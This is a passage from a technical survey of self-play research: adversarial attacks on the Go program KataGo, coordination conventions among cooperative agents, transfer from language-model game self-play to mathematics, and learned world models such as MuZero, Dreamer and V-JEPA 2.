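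Later work has not solved this problem. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes an AlphaZero-style network that misjudges another rare pattern, in which a player lets several stones be captured in order to capture the capturing stones in return. In one problem that Black can solve, the network gave White a value of 0.99 out of a possible 1. The paper suggests that such patterns may be too uncommon in the training data. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its old problem positions correctly, but he still calls the underlying issue unsolved. KataGo has since added transformer networks. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. These gains are in ordinary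 positions, which the earlier networks also handled very well, and they don't show how the new networks would perform against an adversary trained to beat them.

### What more search repairs

Search helps most when a mistake has consequences within a few moves. The gift attack depends on a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so even a modest search often corrects it. The separately trained adversary in the table also depended on its victim searching shallowly, and its win rate dropped from 81% to 4% when the victim went from 512 simulations to 4,096.

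The original ring attack is much harder to stop with more search. Wang and colleagues found that it still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move, and 72% of another 50 when it ran ten million. Ten million is over 2,400 times as much search as 4,096 simulations, and would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The ring's capture may be dozens of moves away, and until it is close, the network gives nearly every position along the way the same wrong value, so averaging those values during search cannot correct the error.

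Any opponent should do worse when KataGo searches more, so as a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. The defended networks needed more extra search than this against the strongest adversaries. By this measure, extra search compensates less efficiently for the networks' blind spots than for ordinary differences in strength.

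Search can still be worthwhile solely because it improves robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studied the battle phase of a digital card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched head-to-head differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it, and the paper attributes the advantage to its search method. A ranking based on head-to-head games would not have shown this gap, though its exact size is uncertain because the researchers trained only one exploiter per agent.

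Results also depend on which unfamiliar opponents a test includes. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared training recipes for another card game, which involves hidden information and chance. One recipe changed how often an agent practised against fixed outside opponents rather than copies of itself. It did best against four outsiders (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models) but was one of the weakest against the other trained agents.

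### Partners with private conventions

In a competitive game, a self-play program has an incentive to find weaknesses in the copy it plays against. That incentive disappears when the players share a reward. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, describe the difference in terms of equilibria. Once two copies have found one way of working together, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so neither tries the alternatives. Training then appears to have succeeded, but it no longer produces new kinds of experience.

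Their simplest example is a game in which two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a small grid with two green squares. The agents lose 1 point each time step and earn 3 points whenever they occupy different green squares. Agents from separate training runs can clash. If red learned "red goes up, blue goes down" and blue learned the reverse, they both go up and don't earn the 3 points. If each run picks its convention at random, half of such pairings fail.

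Researchers detect this problem by pairing agents from separate training runs, as in the laser-tag experiment, a test known as *cross-play*. Cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without any further training is called *zero-shot coordination*. An early remedy was other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It trains a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\big],$$

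where $J$ is the score that two partners earn together and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In effect, the policy has to cooperate with a copy that may use different names for things. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, and two strangers who did this would match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Under random relabelling the nine become indistinguishable, so other-play chooses the tenth lever and scores 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way.

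Hu and colleagues applied the idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Copies of an agent trained together can turn a hint about red cards into an arbitrary code, such as "play your newest card". The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so shuffling them during training makes codes that depend on a particular colour useless. The method improved cross-play, but its designers must know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and it cannot remove conventions that don't depend on those relabellings.

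Conventions matter even among rivals, as in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory but none gets far without others' support. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play to train an agent from scratch for the version without conversation. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human data. Later agents did well among people by combining self-play with a penalty for departing too far from human play, much as AlphaStar did.

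### Varying the partners and the surroundings

Most experiments on this problem use Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering soups. When Carroll and colleagues introduced it as a benchmark in 2019, they found that self-play agents worked well together but much less well with people, and that training with a model of human behaviour helped. Since then, researchers have mostly varied the partners that agents train with. In *fictitious co-play*, for example, an agent trains with self-play agents saved at different stages of their learning, including early stages when they were less skilled.

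Jha and colleagues varied the surroundings instead. They kept ordinary self-play with a single partner but changed the positions of the agents and the green squares in every episode. A fixed habit such as "go up" is useless when the squares keep moving, so an agent does better by watching where its partner is heading. They then paired agents from separate runs on the original layout, which they had excluded from training. A perfectly responsive partner takes three of the 100 steps to reach its square and then earns a net 2 points per step, for a total of 191 out of a notional 200, or 0.955. The agents scored 0.931. Self-play agents trained on that layout did much worse, because their conventions clashed. Fictitious co-play handled new partners on that layout better than self-play did, but failed when the squares moved.

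For Overcooked, the researchers built a generator that can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable kitchens, and gave every method the same 3 billion steps of training. In tests with people, the agents trained on varied kitchens outscored those trained with varied partners, and participants rated them as better teammates than the agents trained by any other method.

It is less clear whether these agents had learned to handle other people's conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) expanded training to include the kinds of states an unfamiliar partner might create, and concluded that poor state coverage explains most coordination failures in the original game. If a stranger leaves an onion in an odd place, the agent may fail because it has never seen that situation, even if it could have handled the stranger's habits. This is closer to KataGo's problem with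 rings than to a clash of conventions. Poor coverage could also explain why random kitchens help so much, since they expose agents to many more states. Gessler and colleagues therefore consider Overcooked unsuitable as a test of coordination. In their replacement, agents need more than full state coverage to coordinate well, and some tasks require partners to work out a shared protocol as they play.

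*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents trained in varied surroundings still keep private conventions. Two agents must choose the same one of two goals and meet there. Agents trained by self-play across many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both positions and partners were new, they scored only about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

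To vary both, the researchers first trained a group of agents separately, each by self-play across many environments, and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. These agents really did differ. In one Overcooked situation, where a cook stands below a pot holding an onion, some preferred to walk left and others to move up or use the pot. A new agent then trained with this frozen group, again across many environments. Jha and colleagues had tried combining the two kinds of variety with standard networks and got poor results, so Zhang and colleagues added a second task: the agent also had to predict the next state. The extra loss is

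$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $z_t$ is the network's internal summary of the episode so far and $a_t$ is its own action. It is large when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. Because the next state also depends on what the partner does, the summary has to contain information about the partner. This amounts to a small world model of the partner and the kitchen together, used to shape what the policy learns and not to plan.

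The resulting agent outperformed the others on the five standard Overcooked kitchens, even though it had never trained in them and most of the other agents had. On 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen failed almost completely. Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play with each type of agent in two of the standard kitchens. The new agent earned the highest average score, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Without the prediction task, its performance in cross-play clearly dropped.

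## Whether language-model self-play transfers to other tasks

The Go programs and Overcooked agents faced unfamiliar positions and partners, but always in the game they had trained on. A language model can be trained on a card game and then tested on mathematics, because both can be presented as text. Several research groups report that such training raises its mathematics scores. This is called *transfer*, which means improvement on kinds of tasks that the training did not include. Self-play could produce such a gain, but so could copying a stronger model's answers, the variety of the games, or ability left over from *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

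### One model in both seats

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had a language model play three text games against itself: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a miniature poker game with three cards) and Simple Negotiation. The same network played both seats, and its prompt stated which seat it occupied. On each turn it wrote some reasoning and then a move. When the game ended, the game's program awarded +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. Nobody graded the reasoning, and no search like AlphaZero's provided better moves to imitate.

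Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ along a *policy gradient*, which makes the text that led to good results more likely and the text that led to bad results less likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p}\sum_{t \in T_p} \big(R_p - b_{G,p}\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p, G)\Big].$$

Here $y_t$ is the text the model wrote at turn $t$ in state $s_t$ of game $G$, $T_p$ is the set of turns taken from seat $p$, and $R_p$ is that seat's result. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely. The *baseline* $b_{G,p}$ is a running average of past results for the same game and seat.

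Suppose the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe has been averaging 0.4. A win from that seat then counts as 0.6 and a draw as −0.4. The second player has been averaging −0.4, so a draw from that seat counts as +0.4. Without the baseline, training would reward the first player's reasoning partly for the luck of moving first. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the update, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1:

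$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Using separate baselines for each seat only reduces noise, but without them the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 updates, and its gains on other tasks disappeared.

Liu and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. After 400 updates of self-play training, its average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Self-play on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4%. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B reached 39.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about as much as the small one, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already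 followed instructions, gained only 2.0 points.

### One model that sets its own problems

A game limits training to situations its rules can produce. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model write its own tasks. One network both proposes and solves small programming problems. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The network has to predict the output, find an input that would produce the given output, or reconstruct the program. A Python interpreter runs the proposed programs, discards the ones that don't work, and checks the network's answers.

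The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1, \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. It receives nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. The proposer is therefore rewarded most for problems that the solver only occasionally solves, much as the robot was rewarded for putting the block somewhere difficult.

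SPIRAL takes its reward from the rules of a game, and Absolute Zero takes it from running code. Neither relies on the model to grade its own answers.

Two 7-billion-parameter models trained in this way on programming problems also improved at mathematics, the general model by 10.9 points and the code-specialised one by 15.2. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues report that expert coding models gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics after reinforcement learning. After the same self-play training, a version built on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote reasoning that the researchers found concerning.

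*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) later tested the two released 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models on other tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, they scored 5.1% and 8.5%, while the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.1%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, they scored 32.8% and 40.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.7%. The comparison is not controlled, because Absolute Zero started from models without instruction training. It suggests, however, that large gains from a low starting point can still leave a model behind a conventionally trained one.

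### The teacher, the games and the self-play

Li and colleagues' GameSmith extends SPIRAL with more games. One language model describes a new game and another writes the code that determines which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won. Fixed template code handles the rewards and hidden information, so a badly written game cannot alter them. A model from a different family then programs the same description independently, and GameSmith discards the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. This process added 26 games to the original three, for 29 game families. Variants bring the total to 336, of which 163 change a game's rules or size and 173 change only how the text represents it.

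With so many variants, a training run sees each one only a few times, which makes SPIRAL's running averages unreliable. Li and colleagues replaced them with a baseline that combines two estimates,

$$b = \frac{K\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average result of the $K$ other plays of the same variant from the same seat in the current batch. The other estimate, $m$, is a prediction from the variant's rules and size, fitted to all earlier games. The weight on $m$ is set by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 4$, four other plays averaging 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. A further term adjusts for how good the current position is.

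The model first learns to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, a step called *distillation*, and then plays against a copy of itself. Li and colleagues compared several versions of this training on Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same amount of text for every distillation run. Their 13 benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, logic, and keeping track of objects and positions.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average over 13 benchmarks |
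|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Distillation on GameSmith games, with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |
| Distillation on the three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Distillation on non-game reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Distillation on GameSmith games | 62.5 |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's baseline | 62.7 |
| The same, then self-play with the new baseline | 64.9 |

The full procedure gains 19.4 points, of which 15.1 come from copying the teacher's play in three games. Training on the teacher's solutions to non-game problems instead gains 15.3, so most of the improvement has little to do with games. A wider variety of games adds 1.9 points and self-play another 2.4. The self-play gain depends on the learning method, since self-play on the same games with SPIRAL's baseline adds only 0.2. On three other models, self-play with the new baseline added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points. One of them, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct,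 did much better with non-game problems (53.7) than with distillation from GameSmith (47.9).

The low score of 28.8 suggests that the written reasoning is what helps, since copying the teacher's moves and answer format without it made the model much worse. (Training a model to answer without reasoning could do damage of its own, so the comparison is not perfect.)

Self-play looks more important in SPIRAL, where the model had not first learned from a teacher and self-play beat imitation of the same Qwen3-32B. The two papers use different benchmarks, so their gains cannot be compared directly. A model probably learns much the same skills from the teacher as from self-play, such as working through a problem in steps and finishing with a definite answer, so whichever comes first would produce most of the gain.

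The figure of 1.9 understates how much variety matters. When Li and colleagues raised the number of families from 4 to 23 but kept the number of recorded games fixed, the average after distillation rose from 59.1 to 63.5, with the largest gain between 4 and 8 families. Adding recordings from the same 29 families stopped helping after about 1,000. Varied kitchens similarly helped the Overcooked agents.

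Distillation from the games helped more with skills that games constantly exercise. Scores rose by 28.5 points in logic and 18.9 in tracking objects and positions, compared with 13.2 in mathematics and only 6.7 in knowledge.

### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

A win rewards everything that the winner wrote along the way. "King beats Queen" may win a hand of poker, but it is no help in algebra, whereas listing the possible cases and computing an expected value might be. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, changed SPIRAL's update to favour the second kind of reasoning. GPT-4 reads transcripts of the games and gives each a score $\varphi$ from 0 to 1 for how abstract the reasoning is, and a score $\psi$ from −1 to 1 for whether it develops from turn to turn. The term $A = R_p - b_{G,p}$ in the policy gradient then becomes

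$$A_{\text{mod}} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi.$$

A win worth 0.6 counts as 0.5 when $\varphi = 0.5$ and $\psi = 1$. When $\varphi = 0$ and $\psi = -1$, it counts as −0.2, so training discourages the reasoning even though it led to a win.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the three SPIRAL games. Its score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 edition. Each test has only 30 questions, so each gain amounts to three more correct answers. Its score on HumanEval, a larger test of programming, rose by 10 percentage points to 77.9%.

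They also tested the model against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash in three unfamiliar games. Its win rate was 0.35 in Snake, 0.96 in Pig Dice and 0.80 in Truth and Deception, compared with 0.15, 0.76 and 0.72 for a model they had trained with SPIRAL. With only ten matches per game, these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 also supplies part of the reward, so we could not tell from even a reliable gain what self-play can do on its own.

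### Similar gains without self-play

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks from *GlyphBench*, a collection of more than 360 game tasks drawn as grids of text characters. The model played alone, so this was not self-play. On new instances of the same tasks, its average return rose from 0.012 to 0.319, out of a maximum of 1.

They tested transfer on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. For comparison, they also trained two copies of the model with the same recipe, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. Game training raised accuracy from 56.04% to 63.48%, compared with 62.29% for mathematics training and 58.98% for programming. The lead over mathematics is small, at 1.19 points, but its 95% interval is 0.38 to 2.02 points, so sampling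 error in the test is unlikely to explain it. The interval doesn't account for differences between training runs, because they did only one run of each kind.

The lead also depended on letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. With limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, mathematics training gave better results. The share of answers that reached the longest limit fell from 22.6% before game training to 6.5% after it, so some of the gain may come from finishing more answers within the limit. The score on recent mathematics competitions hardly changed (78.55% before, 78.42% after), and two tests of real software repairs showed no clear change. Game training did transfer to other tasks, but mostly to short, self-contained puzzles.

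In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what self-play contributes. They trained specialised programs on four board games by self-play, converted records of the programs' searches into written explanations, and used the explanations to guide a language model's own answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. When a simple rule-following bot replaced the self-play programs, the average still reached 33.9, so self-play and search accounted for 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained. In two of the four model settings, mathematics scores hardly changed with either the programs or the bot.

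Language models may not need to train on games to improve at other tasks. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on larger models' solutions to abstract logic exercises and number sequences. The smaller models improved by up to 14.6 points on realistic tasks such as detective puzzles and checking claims from Wikipedia.

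Test procedures can shift scores as much as training does. Molfetta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base, before any extra training, scores 29.7% on AMC-23, another mathematics competition. Liu and colleagues report 42.4% for the same untrained model, and Feng and colleagues report 50%. This 20-point spread is larger than the 19-point gain that Liu and colleagues report on the same test. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL with its official code, the trained model scored 45%, below their figure for the untrained one. The original paper reports 61.6% for the trained model. Comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons between papers, and a single benchmark with a few dozen questions is weak evidence.

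### Learning without outside feedback

In all the self-play so far, something other than the learner decides who won or which answer is right. Qi and colleagues removed that outside check by giving a model puzzles without solutions and having it judge its own answers. In these "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from what they say. More characters make the puzzle harder. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the researchers could also train copies of the model with correct labels for comparison.

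In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to a puzzle and judges each one several times. Answers it mostly judges correct count as good, answers it mostly judges incorrect count as bad, and the rest are dropped. Training makes the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones. In a second version, the model criticises and revises an answer until its verdict changes from incorrect to correct, and it learns to prefer the revision. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three characters and tested on puzzles with up to eight.

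| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Best result from its own judgements, one round | Correct labels, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The largest model nearly closed the gap, while the smallest barely improved. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a second round of training on its own judgements, using puzzles with four or five characters, raised accuracy to 44.8%, the highest of any method without labels. With correct labels in the second round, it reached 53.3%, whether the first round had used correct labels or its own judgements. The model's own judgements could therefore replace correct labels in the first round without lowering final accuracy, but not in the second.

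The 4-billion-parameter model is a poor judge. Shown 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones, which is little better than chance. This can still be enough to learn from. In that sample, an accepted answer has a 55% chance of being correct, and a rejected answer has a 55% chance of being incorrect. If an accepted answer is paired with a rejected one at random, only the accepted answer is correct about 30% of the time, and only the rejected answer is correct about 20% of the time. In the remaining half, both are correct or both are incorrect, so the comparison gives no information about correctness. Over many pairs the errors partly cancel, leaving a weak training signal that favours correct answers. This signal disappears as the model's judgement approaches chance, which is probably why the smallest model gained so little.

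Judging is harder still when a problem has no single answer a program can check. After training on a broad set of questions that included proofs and open-ended science problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on a standard mathematics benchmark. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, though a mismatch between the training questions and the tests may also explain the small gain.

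Outside information can come from documents rather than from a check on each answer. In *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a web page and writes a question with its answer, then tries to answer the question without seeing the page. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 33.3 to 43.1. R-Zero, which uses no outside text and treats agreement among the model's own answers as a sign of correctness, reached 40.6. SPICE, which draws on a fixed collection of documents, reached 41.8. Web pages therefore helped, but R-Zero achieved about three quarters of the gain without them. On a smaller model, SPICE scored slightly higher than WIST.

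### New ability or old ability made reliable

Pretraining usually includes plenty of mathematics, so even if the self-play games contain no algebra, mathematics is less new to a language model than a hidden magnet is to a robot. If the model's mathematics score rises after it plays poker, it may have learned a new way to reason, or it may be using what it had already learned more reliably.

Qi and colleagues favour the second explanation for training without outside feedback. Their evidence comes from giving the model several attempts at each problem. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *pass@32* is the chance that at least one of 32 does. If attempts succeed independently with probability $q$, then

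$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten ($q = 0.1$), its pass@32 is already 0.97. Training that raises $q$ to 0.5 makes a single attempt five times as likely to succeed but barely changes pass@32. If $q$ is practically zero, pass@32 stays near zero until training makes the problem solvable. Qi and colleagues found that training on the model's own judgements could raise pass@1 while leaving pass@32 largely unchanged. Training would have this effect if it made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but enabled it to solve few new ones.

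The policy gradient also makes this outcome likely. It can only reinforce text that the model produces, so a solution that never appears in training is never rewarded. Absolute Zero's proposer gets no reward for problems that the solver always fails. The amount of training is also small. 400 updates on three simple games seem unlikely to teach a model mathematics, and much more likely to change how it approaches a question.

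Liu and colleagues argue that the games do develop reasoning, because the model used the same patterns, such as working through cases and computing expected values, in play and later in mathematics. They also report gains for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, so self-play can add to such training. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that general reasoning can emerge without problems written by people. But a model could have learned case analysis and expected values in pretraining, and self-play might just make it use them more often. One of Zhao and colleagues' results also suggests that the starting model matters. The version specialised in code began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead after the same kind of training.

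A better argument that self-play can create ability comes from AlphaZero, which started with random weights and so had no chess knowledge to draw out. As it improved, it reached new positions and learned from those too. A language model could in principle do the same when a game or a Python interpreter checks its answers. It can learn to reliably solve problems that it first solved once in a thousand attempts, and then begin to solve harder ones. The pass@32 result doesn't rule this out, because the model in that experiment graded itself. But AlphaZero also had search and tens of millions of practice games, and the language-model experiments have had neither.

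GlyphBench offers limited evidence on training with an outside check. Training on games beat training on mathematics on single attempts, but the two were practically tied (74.19% for games and 74.74% for mathematics) when Creus Castanyer and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Game training thus improved reliability more than mathematics training did, but there was no sign that it made more problems solvable.

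General-purpose models settled open mathematical problems in 2026, so they can find answers that people did not already have, but those results do not show that self-play was responsible. A convincing case for self-play would need problems that a model fails even in thousands of attempts before self-play and solves regularly afterwards, with no stronger teacher to copy from.

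## How a learned world model simulates outcomes

AlphaZero can look ahead in chess because its programmers supplied the rules, which give the exact result of every move. Nobody can write down such rules for a robot at an unfamiliar table, or for most situations that a general-purpose system encounters. A world model instead learns from recorded experience to predict the results of actions.

### One predicted step, then three

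Most world models have three kinds of parts. An *encoder* turns the observations so far into an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. A *dynamics function* takes an internal state and an action and predicts the next internal state. *Heads*, usually small networks, read particular quantities off that state, such as the reward, the value or a camera image. In symbols,

$$z_t = \phi(h_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat r_{t+1} = R(\hat z_{t+1}),$$

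where $\phi$ is the encoder, $h_t$ the history of observations and actions, $g$ the dynamics function and $R$ the reward head. A hat marks a prediction.

Suppose the robot's encoder produces two numbers, the block's distance from the left edge of the table and how far it slides per unit of push. One camera image shows the first, but the encoder has to infer the second from earlier pushes. The internal state (20, 4) stands for a block 20 cm from the edge that slides 4 cm per unit. The marked square runs from 38 to 42 cm. For a push of 2 units, the dynamics function should predict (28, 4). From that state, the reward head gives 0 because the block is still short of the square, but the value head gives a higher number than before the push because the block is closer. An image head, or *decoder*, would draw the block at 28 cm.

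A rollout repeats this step without any new observation. For pushes of 2, 2 and 1 units, the predicted positions are 28, 36 and 40 cm and the predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1. For pushes of 2, 2 and 2 units, the predicted final position is 44 cm, which is past the square, and all three predicted rewards are 0. By comparing the two rollouts, the system can choose the gentler final push before the arm moves.

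Because the encoder runs only at the start, an encoding mistake affects the whole rollout. If the encoder placed the block at 22 cm, every later position would be 2 cm off even with perfect dynamics. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) therefore treats encoding, prediction and decoding as separate stages, each of which can fail by itself.

Real internal states are much larger, and their numbers are unlabelled. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, uses about 360,000 numbers for a single frame. What those numbers represent depends on what the model is trained to predict, which is the main difference between designs.

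### Predicting only what the task needs

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a model instead of being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three functions. The representation function encodes observations as an internal state. The dynamics function predicts the next internal state and the reward. The prediction function returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

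Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first position, and feeds in the next $K = 5$ actions that MuZero actually took. At every step it compares the model's outputs with what happened. In slightly different notation from the paper's, the loss is

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r_k) + l^v(G_{t+k}, \hat v_k) + l^p(\hat\pi_{t+k}, p_k) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

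Here $\hat r_k$, $\hat v_k$ and $p_k$ are the reward, value and move probabilities that the model predicts after $k$ imagined actions. Their respective targets are the reward received $r_{t+k}$, a value target $G_{t+k}$ and the search's proportions $\hat\pi_{t+k}$. The value target is the final result in board games, while in Atari games it is the total of the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those. The last term is the same as in AlphaZero's loss.

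This loss does not compare the internal state with the real one or require the model to reproduce an image, so two positions that lead to the same rewards, values and moves can share an internal state even if they look different. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

The underlying idea is *value equivalence*: a model is good enough if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formal definition. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ that assign values to states. A model is value equivalent over $k$ steps if

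$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k v(s_k)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k v(s_k)\Big]$$

for every policy in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. As $k$ grows without limit, the term with $v$ disappears, and the model has to give the correct long-run value of every policy in the set. If the set contains all deterministic policies, planning with the model is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. MuZero's training gives no such guarantee, because its data come from its own earlier policies.

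Value equivalence also depends on the reward. Suppose the table also has a blue square, in a different place each time, and pushing the block there has never earned a reward. A model can be perfectly value equivalent for the marked square even if its internal state contains no information about the blue one. If the task then changes to "push the block onto the blue square", the model can still predict where the block will go, but its state doesn't include the blue square's location.

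### Predicting images

The Dreamer agents learn by practising inside a world model that predicts what they would see. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from its own play, without human recordings. When the researchers blocked different training signals from shaping its internal state, they found that the agent depended mainly on reconstructing observations and less on predicting rewards and values.

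Dreamer 4, described by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, has two main networks. The first, called a tokenizer, compresses each video frame and learns to restore it, with up to 90% of the image hidden during training. The second is the dynamics model. It receives the earlier frames in compressed form, the actions, and a version of the next frame mixed with random noise,

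$$\tilde z = (1 - \tau)\, z_{\text{noise}} + \tau\, z_{\text{clean}},$$

and learns to recover the clean version. The amount of noise varies, from a nearly clean frame ($\tau$ close to 1) to pure noise ($\tau = 0$). To imagine a frame, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. Different starting noise can give different frames, so the model can represent several possible outcomes of one action, whereas MuZero's dynamics function always returns the same one.

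This kind of training needs no rewards and few records of actions. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained a model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but gave it the player's mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of image similarity, the model achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. A model can therefore learn most of how the game behaves from video alone, and learn what the controls do from a much smaller amount of video with recorded actions.

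A model that predicts images is designed to leave out less, but how much a detail affects the loss depends partly on how much of the screen it fills. In Dreamer 4's rollouts, the inventory icons sometimes blur or change. They are small, yet they determine what a player can make. The model's context also covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so it loses anything that has been out of view for longer.

### Predicting abstract representations

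A model that predicts images has to account for details that nobody can predict exactly, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, instead predicts an encoder's representation of the future. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a dynamics model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The recordings had no rewards or task labels and included failed attempts.

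Each training clip has 16 frames. If $z_k$ is the encoder's representation of frame $k$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \lVert \hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1} \rVert_1 + \lVert \hat z_3^{\,\text{roll}} - z_3 \rVert_1,$$

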